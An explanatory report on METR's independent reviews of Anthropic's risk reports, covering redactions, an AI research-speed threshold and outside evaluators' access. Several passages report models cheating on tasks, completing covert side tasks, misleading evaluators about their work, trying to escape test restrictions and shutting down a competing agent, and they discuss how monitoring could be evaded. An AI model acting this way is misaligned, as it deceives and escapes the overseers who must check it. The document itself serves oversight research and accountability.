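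Anthropic's private answers to METR did not always help the company. In one published test, Opus 4.6 did significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more inclined to suspect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. The published result probably overstated the model's danger rather than concealing it. Still, Anthropic had reason to doubt a figure in a public document, which shows why someone should check the published facts as well as the redactions.

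Anthropic also argued that Opus 4.6 was probably safe because it closely resembled Opus 4.5. After Anthropic privately described the changes in scale and training between the two, METR thought they were plausibly large enough that Opus 4.5's good behaviour offered no strong assurance about Opus 4.6. Anthropic's check before publication altered METR's text only on this subject. METR reworded the issue to reveal less about the changes, and disclosed this. The edit may well have been innocent, since AI companies closely guard the scale of their training and METR said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing detail. But it did remove detail on a point where private evidence had weakened Anthropic's case.

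### Agreement on Opus 4.6, with reservations

METR did not need private access for all of its criticisms. To show that Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of a junior researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It wrote in the risk report that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR compared this with the system card, the technical document Anthropic published with the model. According to the system card, three employees had first said that such a replacement was likely within three months and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them, and it also did not think so small a survey would reliably catch a dangerous new ability. Anyone could have compared the two documents, but few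 people would read both closely enough.

The survey was part of one of METR's two main objections, that Anthropic had provided very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. The other concerned the alignment assessment, Anthropic's set of tests for hidden bad goals. METR expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, in which case good behaviour in them would prove little. In its own tests of how long a task each model could complete, METR also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had used different infrastructure and detection methods for the two. Cheating on a software task is low-severity misbehaviour, but Anthropic's assessment had missed some misbehaviour at that level, and METR thought it might have missed more.

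METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. It also wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. Such a record is reasonable evidence about a released model, but a company would not have it for a model used only internally, or when deciding whether to release a model.

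Anthropic revised the report after seeing METR's draft review, and METR published a review of each version. In its accompanying post, METR (2026) recommended the review of the original version, dated 11 February, because it covered the report as METR first received it. After the revisions, METR removed two significant and six minor issues from its review, along with one already settled in correspondence. Publishing both reviews let readers see each weakness that Anthropic had repaired after METR objected, whereas in the pilot they had learned only how many issues the earlier draft contained.

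### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next general risk report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page document covers February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's cybersecurity-focused reading of it. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The new rating reflected Mythos 5's behaviour in tests designed to bring out its worst tendencies, according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. The model misled evaluators about the quality of its work, tried to get round its test environment's restrictions, and in one experiment shut down a competing AI agent.

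Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the argument about misalignment into eight claims. The most serious possibility it covers is "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", a serious fault that appears across many situations but that Anthropic has failed to detect. Anthropic considers this very unlikely, but if such a fault does exist, it thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore relies heavily on two of the other claims, that the fault is very unlikely to exist and that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

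Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. They called their work "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because of the company's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

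Both opinions can be true, just as a smoke alarm can be unreliable in a house that is not on fire. But the reason for the agreement matters, because if the models were safe because Anthropic had trained them well or could reliably stop them, some of that protection might carry over to later models. Safety that comes from limited ability would not carry over, since each new model is supposed to be more capable than the last. METR had also relied on limited ability in the pilot, when the model was unreliable on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work.

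The private text mattered most for judging Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic checks its staff's use of its models for signs of misbehaviour, both by having automated systems review the records afterwards and by blocking some actions before they happen. In March, METR had recommended that Anthropic raise the share of activity it monitored in Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. By October, the public report contained a long appendix on monitoring. But Jurkovic and colleagues had also read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

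METR had reported nothing like this about the redactions in the earlier rounds. In the pilot, the redacted evidence that mattered had supported Anthropic's case, and in the Opus 4.6 report, the redacted passages had made little difference. This time, the missing material would have made careful readers less confident in one of the company's main safeguards. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold it, since examples of what monitoring misses could help someone evade monitoring, and could teach a future model to evade it if they entered the model's training data. But withholding the material left the public with too favourable a picture until METR corrected it two months later.

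The decline in METR's confidence over the three rounds has more than one possible cause. The models became more capable and misbehaved in more worrying ways, and METR saw less each time. It had test data and spoken answers in the pilot and an extended written exchange in the second round, but only the report itself in the third. Some of its doubts in October might have disappeared if it had been able to ask questions, as several did in March. Limited access explains METR's concern about the withheld examples less well, because METR became more worried by seeing more than the public did.

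### What readers can take from a redaction statement

METR now attaches a short redaction statement to its reviews. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that none of the companies' redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers who trust METR can therefore treat the published reasoning as nearly complete.

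In a narrower statement in the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and that METR changed none of its conclusions before publication. Readers therefore have METR's full review. That doesn't mean they have Anthropic's full report, though a hurried reader could easily take "no redactions" to cover both. To judge the monitoring, readers also needed METR's separate remark that the withheld examples had lowered its opinion of it. Such a remark is probably the most useful thing an evaluator can publish about evidence it can't show, because readers can tell from it which part of the public account to adjust and in which direction.

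A redaction statement is only as reliable as the material the company supplies. When METR announced the pilot review, it said it had assumed Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith, and warned that its practices would not work against a developer that tried to game the process. A company could, for example, leave an awkward fact out of the report from the start, so that there was nothing to redact, or answer a narrow question truthfully without mentioning a related problem. METR could then be badly misled even though its redaction statement was honest.

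A company can give a reviewer false answers without being dishonest. Anthropic was mistaken about its own training when it first answered METR's question about the chain of thought. In the August 2026 report, according to ai.rud.is, it also disclosed a previously overlooked eleven-month gap in one of its protections against chemical and biological misuse. A reviewer who had asked about that protection during those months might have received a sincere but false answer. Catching such errors takes raw records, interviews with many employees instead of one, or tests of the safeguards themselves. METR recommended such tests in March, suggesting deliberate attempts to defeat Anthropic's monitoring and its scans of training environments.

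Readers must also take METR's word for what the hidden text contains. The blogger Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that they should not. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if it were bound by the rules for accountants. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports a related criticism, that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for its access. These objections are serious, though the reviews offer some evidence against them, since an organisation eager to please Anthropic would be unlikely to call its report "far from adequate". But METR has also agreed with Anthropic's overall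 rating all three times. This could be because the risk really was low or because METR was too lenient, and outsiders can't tell which without the evidence METR saw.

The veto is a further reason for doubt, because a reviewer who knows that a company can suppress the whole review may soften the draft before anyone asks. Anthropic did not use the veto in either round in which METR reports that it existed. During the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic let METR say publicly that the work was under way, so people would at least have noticed if no review had appeared. METR said in March that it wanted to limit Anthropic's control to redactions in future. The October review still came under the old terms, because Anthropic had engaged the reviewers before announcing a new policy on independent evaluators. By 5 November METR had published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's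 Risk Report* (2026), which covers the same report. For that review, METR had far more access and an explicit right to disclose whether its findings depended on anything Anthropic had redacted.

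## Anthropic's research-speed threshold in public and private versions

METR's November review concerns the danger that AI will speed up AI research and development (R&D) until people can no longer keep up with the results. If a company's models help build their successors, each new model can arrive sooner than the last, leaving staff less time to check it before it starts work on the next. AI researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. A weak form of it probably exists wherever engineers use AI to build AI, so its speed is what matters for safety.

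Anthropic's policy sets a warning threshold for the speed of its research. A post on the forum LessWrong, *AI hallucinating misleading information*, quotes the definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". Anthropic would cross the threshold by making as much progress in one year as it would have made in two before AI assistance. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. She takes the security plan to mean protection against the best-resourced hackers in the world.

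Once Anthropic crosses the threshold, it must also get outside review of any risk report it has significantly redacted. Crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige the company to stop training, because version 3 of the policy dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. The threshold is therefore mainly useful as a warning, and outsiders can act on it only if Anthropic tells them when the threshold is crossed.

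### The February report

Anthropic first tried to show that it was well short of the danger in February 2026. In a risk report that month, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. METR replied in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Much of the argument rested on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative, probably by mistake, and a single answer can affect the results of such a small survey.

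METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. A model that cannot replace any researcher may still let all of them work much faster, so whether it can do a researcher's job alone is the wrong test for a danger that comes from speed. METR recommended that Anthropic report other evidence that would give earlier warning.

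METR still agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. Evidence from after Opus 4.6's release reassured it, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions in the February report. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company relied substantially on private evidence from its internal research tests, its monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey. It published only summaries of the results. METR had seen some of this material through other work with Anthropic, but did not review whether the company was right to leave it out. Readers who looked only for marked redactions would have missed how little of the report they could check.

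In its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic listed an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to its policy since February.

### "Less than two" and "about two"

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa (2026) quotes both versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* and reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Rodriguez gives the same figure, and quotes the public report as saying that progress had sped up "by less than a factor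 of 2".

At twice its old speed, a company makes two years of old-pace progress in 365 days. At 1.97 times, it needs 730 ÷ 1.97, or about 370.6 days. The difference is less than a week, and nobody can measure research progress that precisely.

"Less than two" could also mean much slower progress. At 1.2 times the old speed, two years of progress takes 20 months, and at 1.5 times it takes 16. A reader who thought every value from 1.2 to 2 equally likely would have guessed 1.6, or 15 months. "About two" would have ruled out most of that range. According to Brinsa, METR similarly suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

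The public wording also hid how uncertain Anthropic was. To illustrate with invented error sizes, suppose the best estimate is 1.97 and the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. The chance that the true figure exceeds two is about 44%. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, but even if the curve is centred on 1.8, the chance is still about 16%. With any realistic uncertainty, a company this close to its threshold cannot be sure which side it is on, and Anthropic acknowledged this in private.

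Other parts of the public report were more candid than this phrase. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported at the time that the company was warning of early signs of acceleration and of growing uncertainty about the risks from autonomous systems. Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software. According to the LessWrong post, the report also showed model capabilities growing faster than a straight line would predict. An attentive reader in August could therefore tell that research was speeding up, but not that the company was almost at its threshold and might have passed it.

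Ryan Greenblatt, who studies these risks professionally, underestimated the speed-up. He had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He could have read "less than two" in August and had no reason to change his mind. After METR published its findings in November, he said he had been seriously wrong, as Rodriguez reports. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before thezvi wrote, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, which is also consistent with 1.97 but much less informative than the exact figure.

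METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Both can be true because a company sets an early warning level below the point of serious danger to allow time to prepare, though readers who learn of the crossing months later have less of that time.

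### METR's measurement of the speed-up

Alongside the review, METR published a much larger investigation of how fast Anthropic was improving its models and why. The investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, a later period than the risk report covers, so it cannot by itself establish where Anthropic stood in July.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on data that outsiders almost never see. thezvi quotes METR's summary of the material, which included:

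- test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amount that AI agents spent on them
- historical figures on the efficiency of training methods, and on the computing power used in different kinds of training
- headcount, and which staff Anthropic credited with which advances
- surveys in which teams estimated how much AI had sped them up
- spending on AI agents, lines of code, and internal documents on research that models had done autonomously

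METR also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff. The scope was wide, but Anthropic and METR had set it beforehand and excluded particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers met METR frequently, collected data and ran analyses, and METR believed they knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration. Their help must have been valuable, but it also made METR depend on the company's own experts to explain the company's figures. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. According to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

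Most of the METR team concluded that, as of October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that can be graded, such as a coding problem with a right answer. Research also includes deciding which problem to work on, and METR could say much less about whether that had sped up.

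The main public evidence is a trend in test scores. Anthropic combines the results of many tests into a single number, using its own version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That is roughly two years of progress at the old pace in one year, with an interval of 18 to almost 34 months.

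That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers error in each model's score but not the choice of models. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Two is well inside both ranges, so the published scores alone are not enough to determine whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold.

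The result also depends on unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. As thezvi concedes, one can argue from the released models alone that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. The unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible, but an outsider who followed every launch would not have had these data points, which matter most.

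The philosopher Toby Ord still prefers the explanation of a single jump, because Mythos came from a much larger training run and such runs usually produce a one-off gain. He argues that, after allowing for this gain, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast, well below the threshold. Rodriguez thinks this is a fair point about the scores. She also reports a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who said the scores were the only part of the analysis that Anthropic had left in, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Ord's objection is reasonable, and readers have to trust METR that the redacted evidence answers it.

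Some of the remaining doubts are easier to check with public information. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models, perhaps because Anthropic was catching up after a slow period before late 2025. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result against public data expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

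### How much of it comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and now tried many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

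In informal Slack polls, staff also reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, with the best internal model. The Indian Express notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher may write code 12 times faster but wait just as long for a training run to finish, so a figure like this is a poor measure of how fast the company gets better models.

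The AI share matters because there are two ways to understand the threshold. The definition quoted on LessWrong compares today's pace with an earlier pace, whatever caused the change. Benzinga described the August report as comparing the pace of Anthropic's research with what it would be without AI. These comparisons give different results on METR's central figures. If the old pace is 1 and the present pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2. AI therefore makes research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2), which is short of a doubling.

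On the other hand, measuring against METR's baseline could understate the speedup, because engineers were already using AI to write code during the baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025. If that help had made research 10% faster than it was before AI, a speed of 1.9 times the baseline would be 2.09 times the "pre-AI-assisted" rate. An outside auditor would need Anthropic to specify the baseline and say whether speedups from other causes count before arguing over whether the figure is 1.97 or 2.

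According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, based on her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy.

### The redacted evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not already public, though METR could again disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

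This is a much larger removal than the five passages in the Opus 4.6 report. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. The accounts by Rodriguez and thezvi give an idea of where the gaps fall:

| Question | What readers of the public version learn | What Anthropic removed |
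|---|---|---|
| How much faster is progress? | About twice as fast, with the test scores behind the 1.9 estimate | Other evidence that made METR take the doubling more seriously |
| How much is due to AI? | About 80%, with some staff remarks and poll results | Most of the reasoning behind the figure |
| Will anything slow it down soon? | METR saw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but was not confident | The analysis of individual bottlenecks |
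| What data did METR see? | A summary list | The detailed description |

The missing analysis of bottlenecks matters a great deal for planning. A doubling in the pace of progress may be temporary if data or computing power is about to run short, but it could lead to further acceleration if nothing is in the way. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so outside experts might well have disagreed with its final view if they had seen the same material.

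METR acknowledged that its report did not achieve "evidence transparency", meaning that readers could not examine the evidence and judge the conclusion for themselves. It wrote that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" for questions of such importance. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. This ambiguity makes the redactions more harmful. A trustworthy reviewer can tell the public what a hidden fact means if it has only one sensible reading, but the public gains more from having other people look when experts who have seen everything remain uncertain.

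### McCandlish's defence

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions on the day the assessment appeared. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He said Anthropic had decided not to share exactly what was driving the speed-up, partly for commercial secrecy and partly because publication "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He called this a trade-off and said he thought Anthropic had made the right call, though the company was still weighing it. ETV Bharat reproduces his whole post. According to Brinsa, METR recorded the company's reasons without endorsing them.

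The roadmap argument holds for some of this evidence. METR had seen which training methods had become more efficient, which staff had produced the advances, and where models were starting to do research alone. If most of the gain came from one use of AI in training, a rival could read about it and try it within weeks.

But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping these details private, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. It described the redactions to METR as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In the Opus 4.6 report, it had labelled each redaction with a reason, which METR could accept or correct. This time there were many more redactions and only a general description of them, so readers can't tell how many of the passages would speed up a dangerous race and how many would merely help a competitor.

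The argument is much weaker for the speed itself, because a rival can't learn from the figure 1.97 how to reach it. Anthropic also let METR publish newer and more striking figures in November, including the 1.9 estimate and the 80% share. If those were safe to release, it is hard to see why "about two, and possibly more" was not safe in August. Anthropic had also already told competitors that AI was making its research significantly faster, which weakens the objection that the mere news of a doubling encourages them to invest in automating their own research.

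Anthropic has also argued for publishing this kind of measurement, and said other companies could regularly publish comparable ones. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* covers the company's own figures. Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research Claude could complete mostly by itself from a general instruction, with people supervising, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. It also reported that about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform. This suggests that Anthropic regards overall measures of automation as safe to share, even while it protects the methods behind them.

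McCandlish's defence therefore works better for most of what Anthropic removed from METR's assessment than for the public wording in August. The public needs to know whether the company has crossed the threshold, how sure it is, and which definition it used. A company can state all of this in a few sentences without explaining how it trains its models. Disclosing the detailed evidence to a public authority might avoid giving rivals a roadmap, and thezvi backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena that evidence.

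Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose its August wording to escape scrutiny. It had approached METR earlier in the year, expecting progress to keep accelerating, and it gave METR more access than METR had expected. Still, the company decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold that can make outside review compulsory. An outside opinion is most useful when the private estimate is just below two, but the policy does not require one in that case.

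### Anthropic's later answer

McCandlish promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing, including where it stood against its policy. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic then told investors in its latest filing for the share sale that it had crossed the threshold, judging by both its current pace and what it expected from its next models.

Rodriguez does not date the filing. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, Anthropic first published its registration statement on 26 October and amended it on 2 November. Rodriguez probably means a later amendment, because she writes that the news arrived as she was finishing her piece on METR's report of 5 November.

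The filing records Anthropic's current position but doesn't settle whether the company had already crossed the threshold in July, when METR thought it plausible that it had. The filing also means that the protections Anthropic promised are now due. Rodriguez wants to see the stronger security and the monitoring that the company said it would have in place by this point. She reports that Anthropic said in the filing only that it was evaluating the implications.

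## Outside evaluators with access inside the companies

When METR studied how fast Anthropic's research was moving, it relied on two Anthropic researchers to collect data and run analyses. Under an arrangement that Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, six METR employees have office space at the company, Anthropic laptops and access to its internal systems. These embedded evaluators are outsiders with almost the same access as employees, and they can look for evidence that people at the company didn't think to share or didn't want to share.

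### Anthropic's three levels of access

Anthropic is developing three levels of access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrowly defined questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and may publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators may challenge them in public. The top level has similar publication rights and adds employee-like access, which only METR has so far.

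SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve a new evaluator's reports while the evaluator learns how its models work and builds a relationship with the company. This arrangement is a sensible way to protect secrets, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to go easy on the chapter, because Anthropic will decide whether to expand its access and freedom to publish.

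Six METR employees can use roughly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. That could matter as much as access to the tools and systems, since METR managed to interview only one employee for its 2025 pilot review. METR may publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic has given up the veto it held over earlier reviews and can only require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can describe those redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

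News reports differ on whether METR can see Anthropic's most sensitive material. An early version of the Reuters story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, gives customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture as examples of what Anthropic may remove from METR's publications. The later version describes customer data, privileged information and architecture as off limits. METR has to see the details of a model's architecture to take them into account, or to warn readers that redacting them affects its conclusion. For example, if a new architecture let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, monitoring the written reasoning would be less useful, and an evaluator who didn't know about the change could easily overrate that monitoring.

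On either reading, the categories are much narrower than the "other confidential business information" that Anthropic's policy on risk reports protects. But they evidently do not apply to all of METR's work at the company. METR's assessment of research speed, which came out three weeks after the announcement, had some key findings redacted because that project had broader redaction terms.

### How the terms changed

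METR had far fewer rights in its early work with AI companies. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the organisation wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, since it had worked under nondisclosure agreements and provided no meaningful oversight. Some restrictions lasted well into 2026. When it published its June tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text.

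In a pilot from 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies could redact claims before METR used them publicly, according to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an online summary of the pilot. The companies saw a draft of the joint report about a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

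Any company could also have left the pilot silently, and METR would have treated it as never having taken part. This probably made it easier to recruit four rivals for an untried exercise. But the public can't know whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew because it disliked the results, so the report may make the industry look better than it is. METR planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

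That summer, two evaluators got deep access to OpenAI but very little freedom to publish. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could read code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but they had escorts on site and their OpenAI devices never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it.

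Access and publication rights are therefore separate, although Anthropic's levels combine them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access for tests of dangerous capabilities. They distinguish how much access evaluators have to the model itself, what else the company tells them, and how much time they have. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify any of these.

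Publication was harder to negotiate. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence" a few days later. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation published in The Indian Express, quotes two unnamed people who said both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. The approval right at Anthropic's lowest level is consistent with both accounts, since the company may have wanted control over some evaluators and not others.

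METR made its own proposal on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR wrote that evaluators experimenting on unreleased models should ideally have the same code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The proposal's title on METR's website describes it as a way of "better informing the public" about loss-of-control risks. That aim is more modest than certifying a model, and METR does not offer the proposal as an assurance of safety.

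OpenAI has since agreed to less, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access on 12 September. On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), who writes as thezvi, welcomed the work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but said that it did not meet Altman's pledge. METR's alignment assessment will cover a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed more. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so its work looks closer to consulting than to auditing.

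Apollo has the most detailed terms. Its team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI, checking whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions and whether anyone would notice if they did. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and that it chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) But OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

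Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. The rule keeps rumours out of the reports, and a formal attestation gives the public a statement it can hold the company to. But an employee's warning about something nobody wrote down may never reach the public in a useful form.

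### What each depth of audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) provides a scale for comparing these arrangements. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in how much an auditor sees and how much it must take on trust.

| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Remote use of several versions of a model, a few internal documents, the company's written statements | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Any intentional concealment, and gaps between documents and practice |
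| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Deeper access to key models, sample logs, safety cases, decision records, interviews across departments | The company's own test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release procedure this time | Undisclosed training runs, long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, an account of all computing power used, authority to examine any decision | The company has carried out no hidden training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
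| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even assuming that it tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. The leading companies could easily afford these audits. The obstacles to AAL-3 are technical and organisational, since it relies on things like cryptographic proof of what a company has trained. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 if large investments began soon.

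METR's access inside Anthropic most closely resembles AAL-2. At that level, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests, compare written procedures with what staff actually did, and confirm that the model they tested is the one in use. They base their conclusions mainly on this direct evidence and much less on what the company tells them. Such work would fill a gap in Anthropic's policy, which doesn't require any outsider to check reported figures against the raw results. METR's access seems to permit this work, but six people may not have time to do it.

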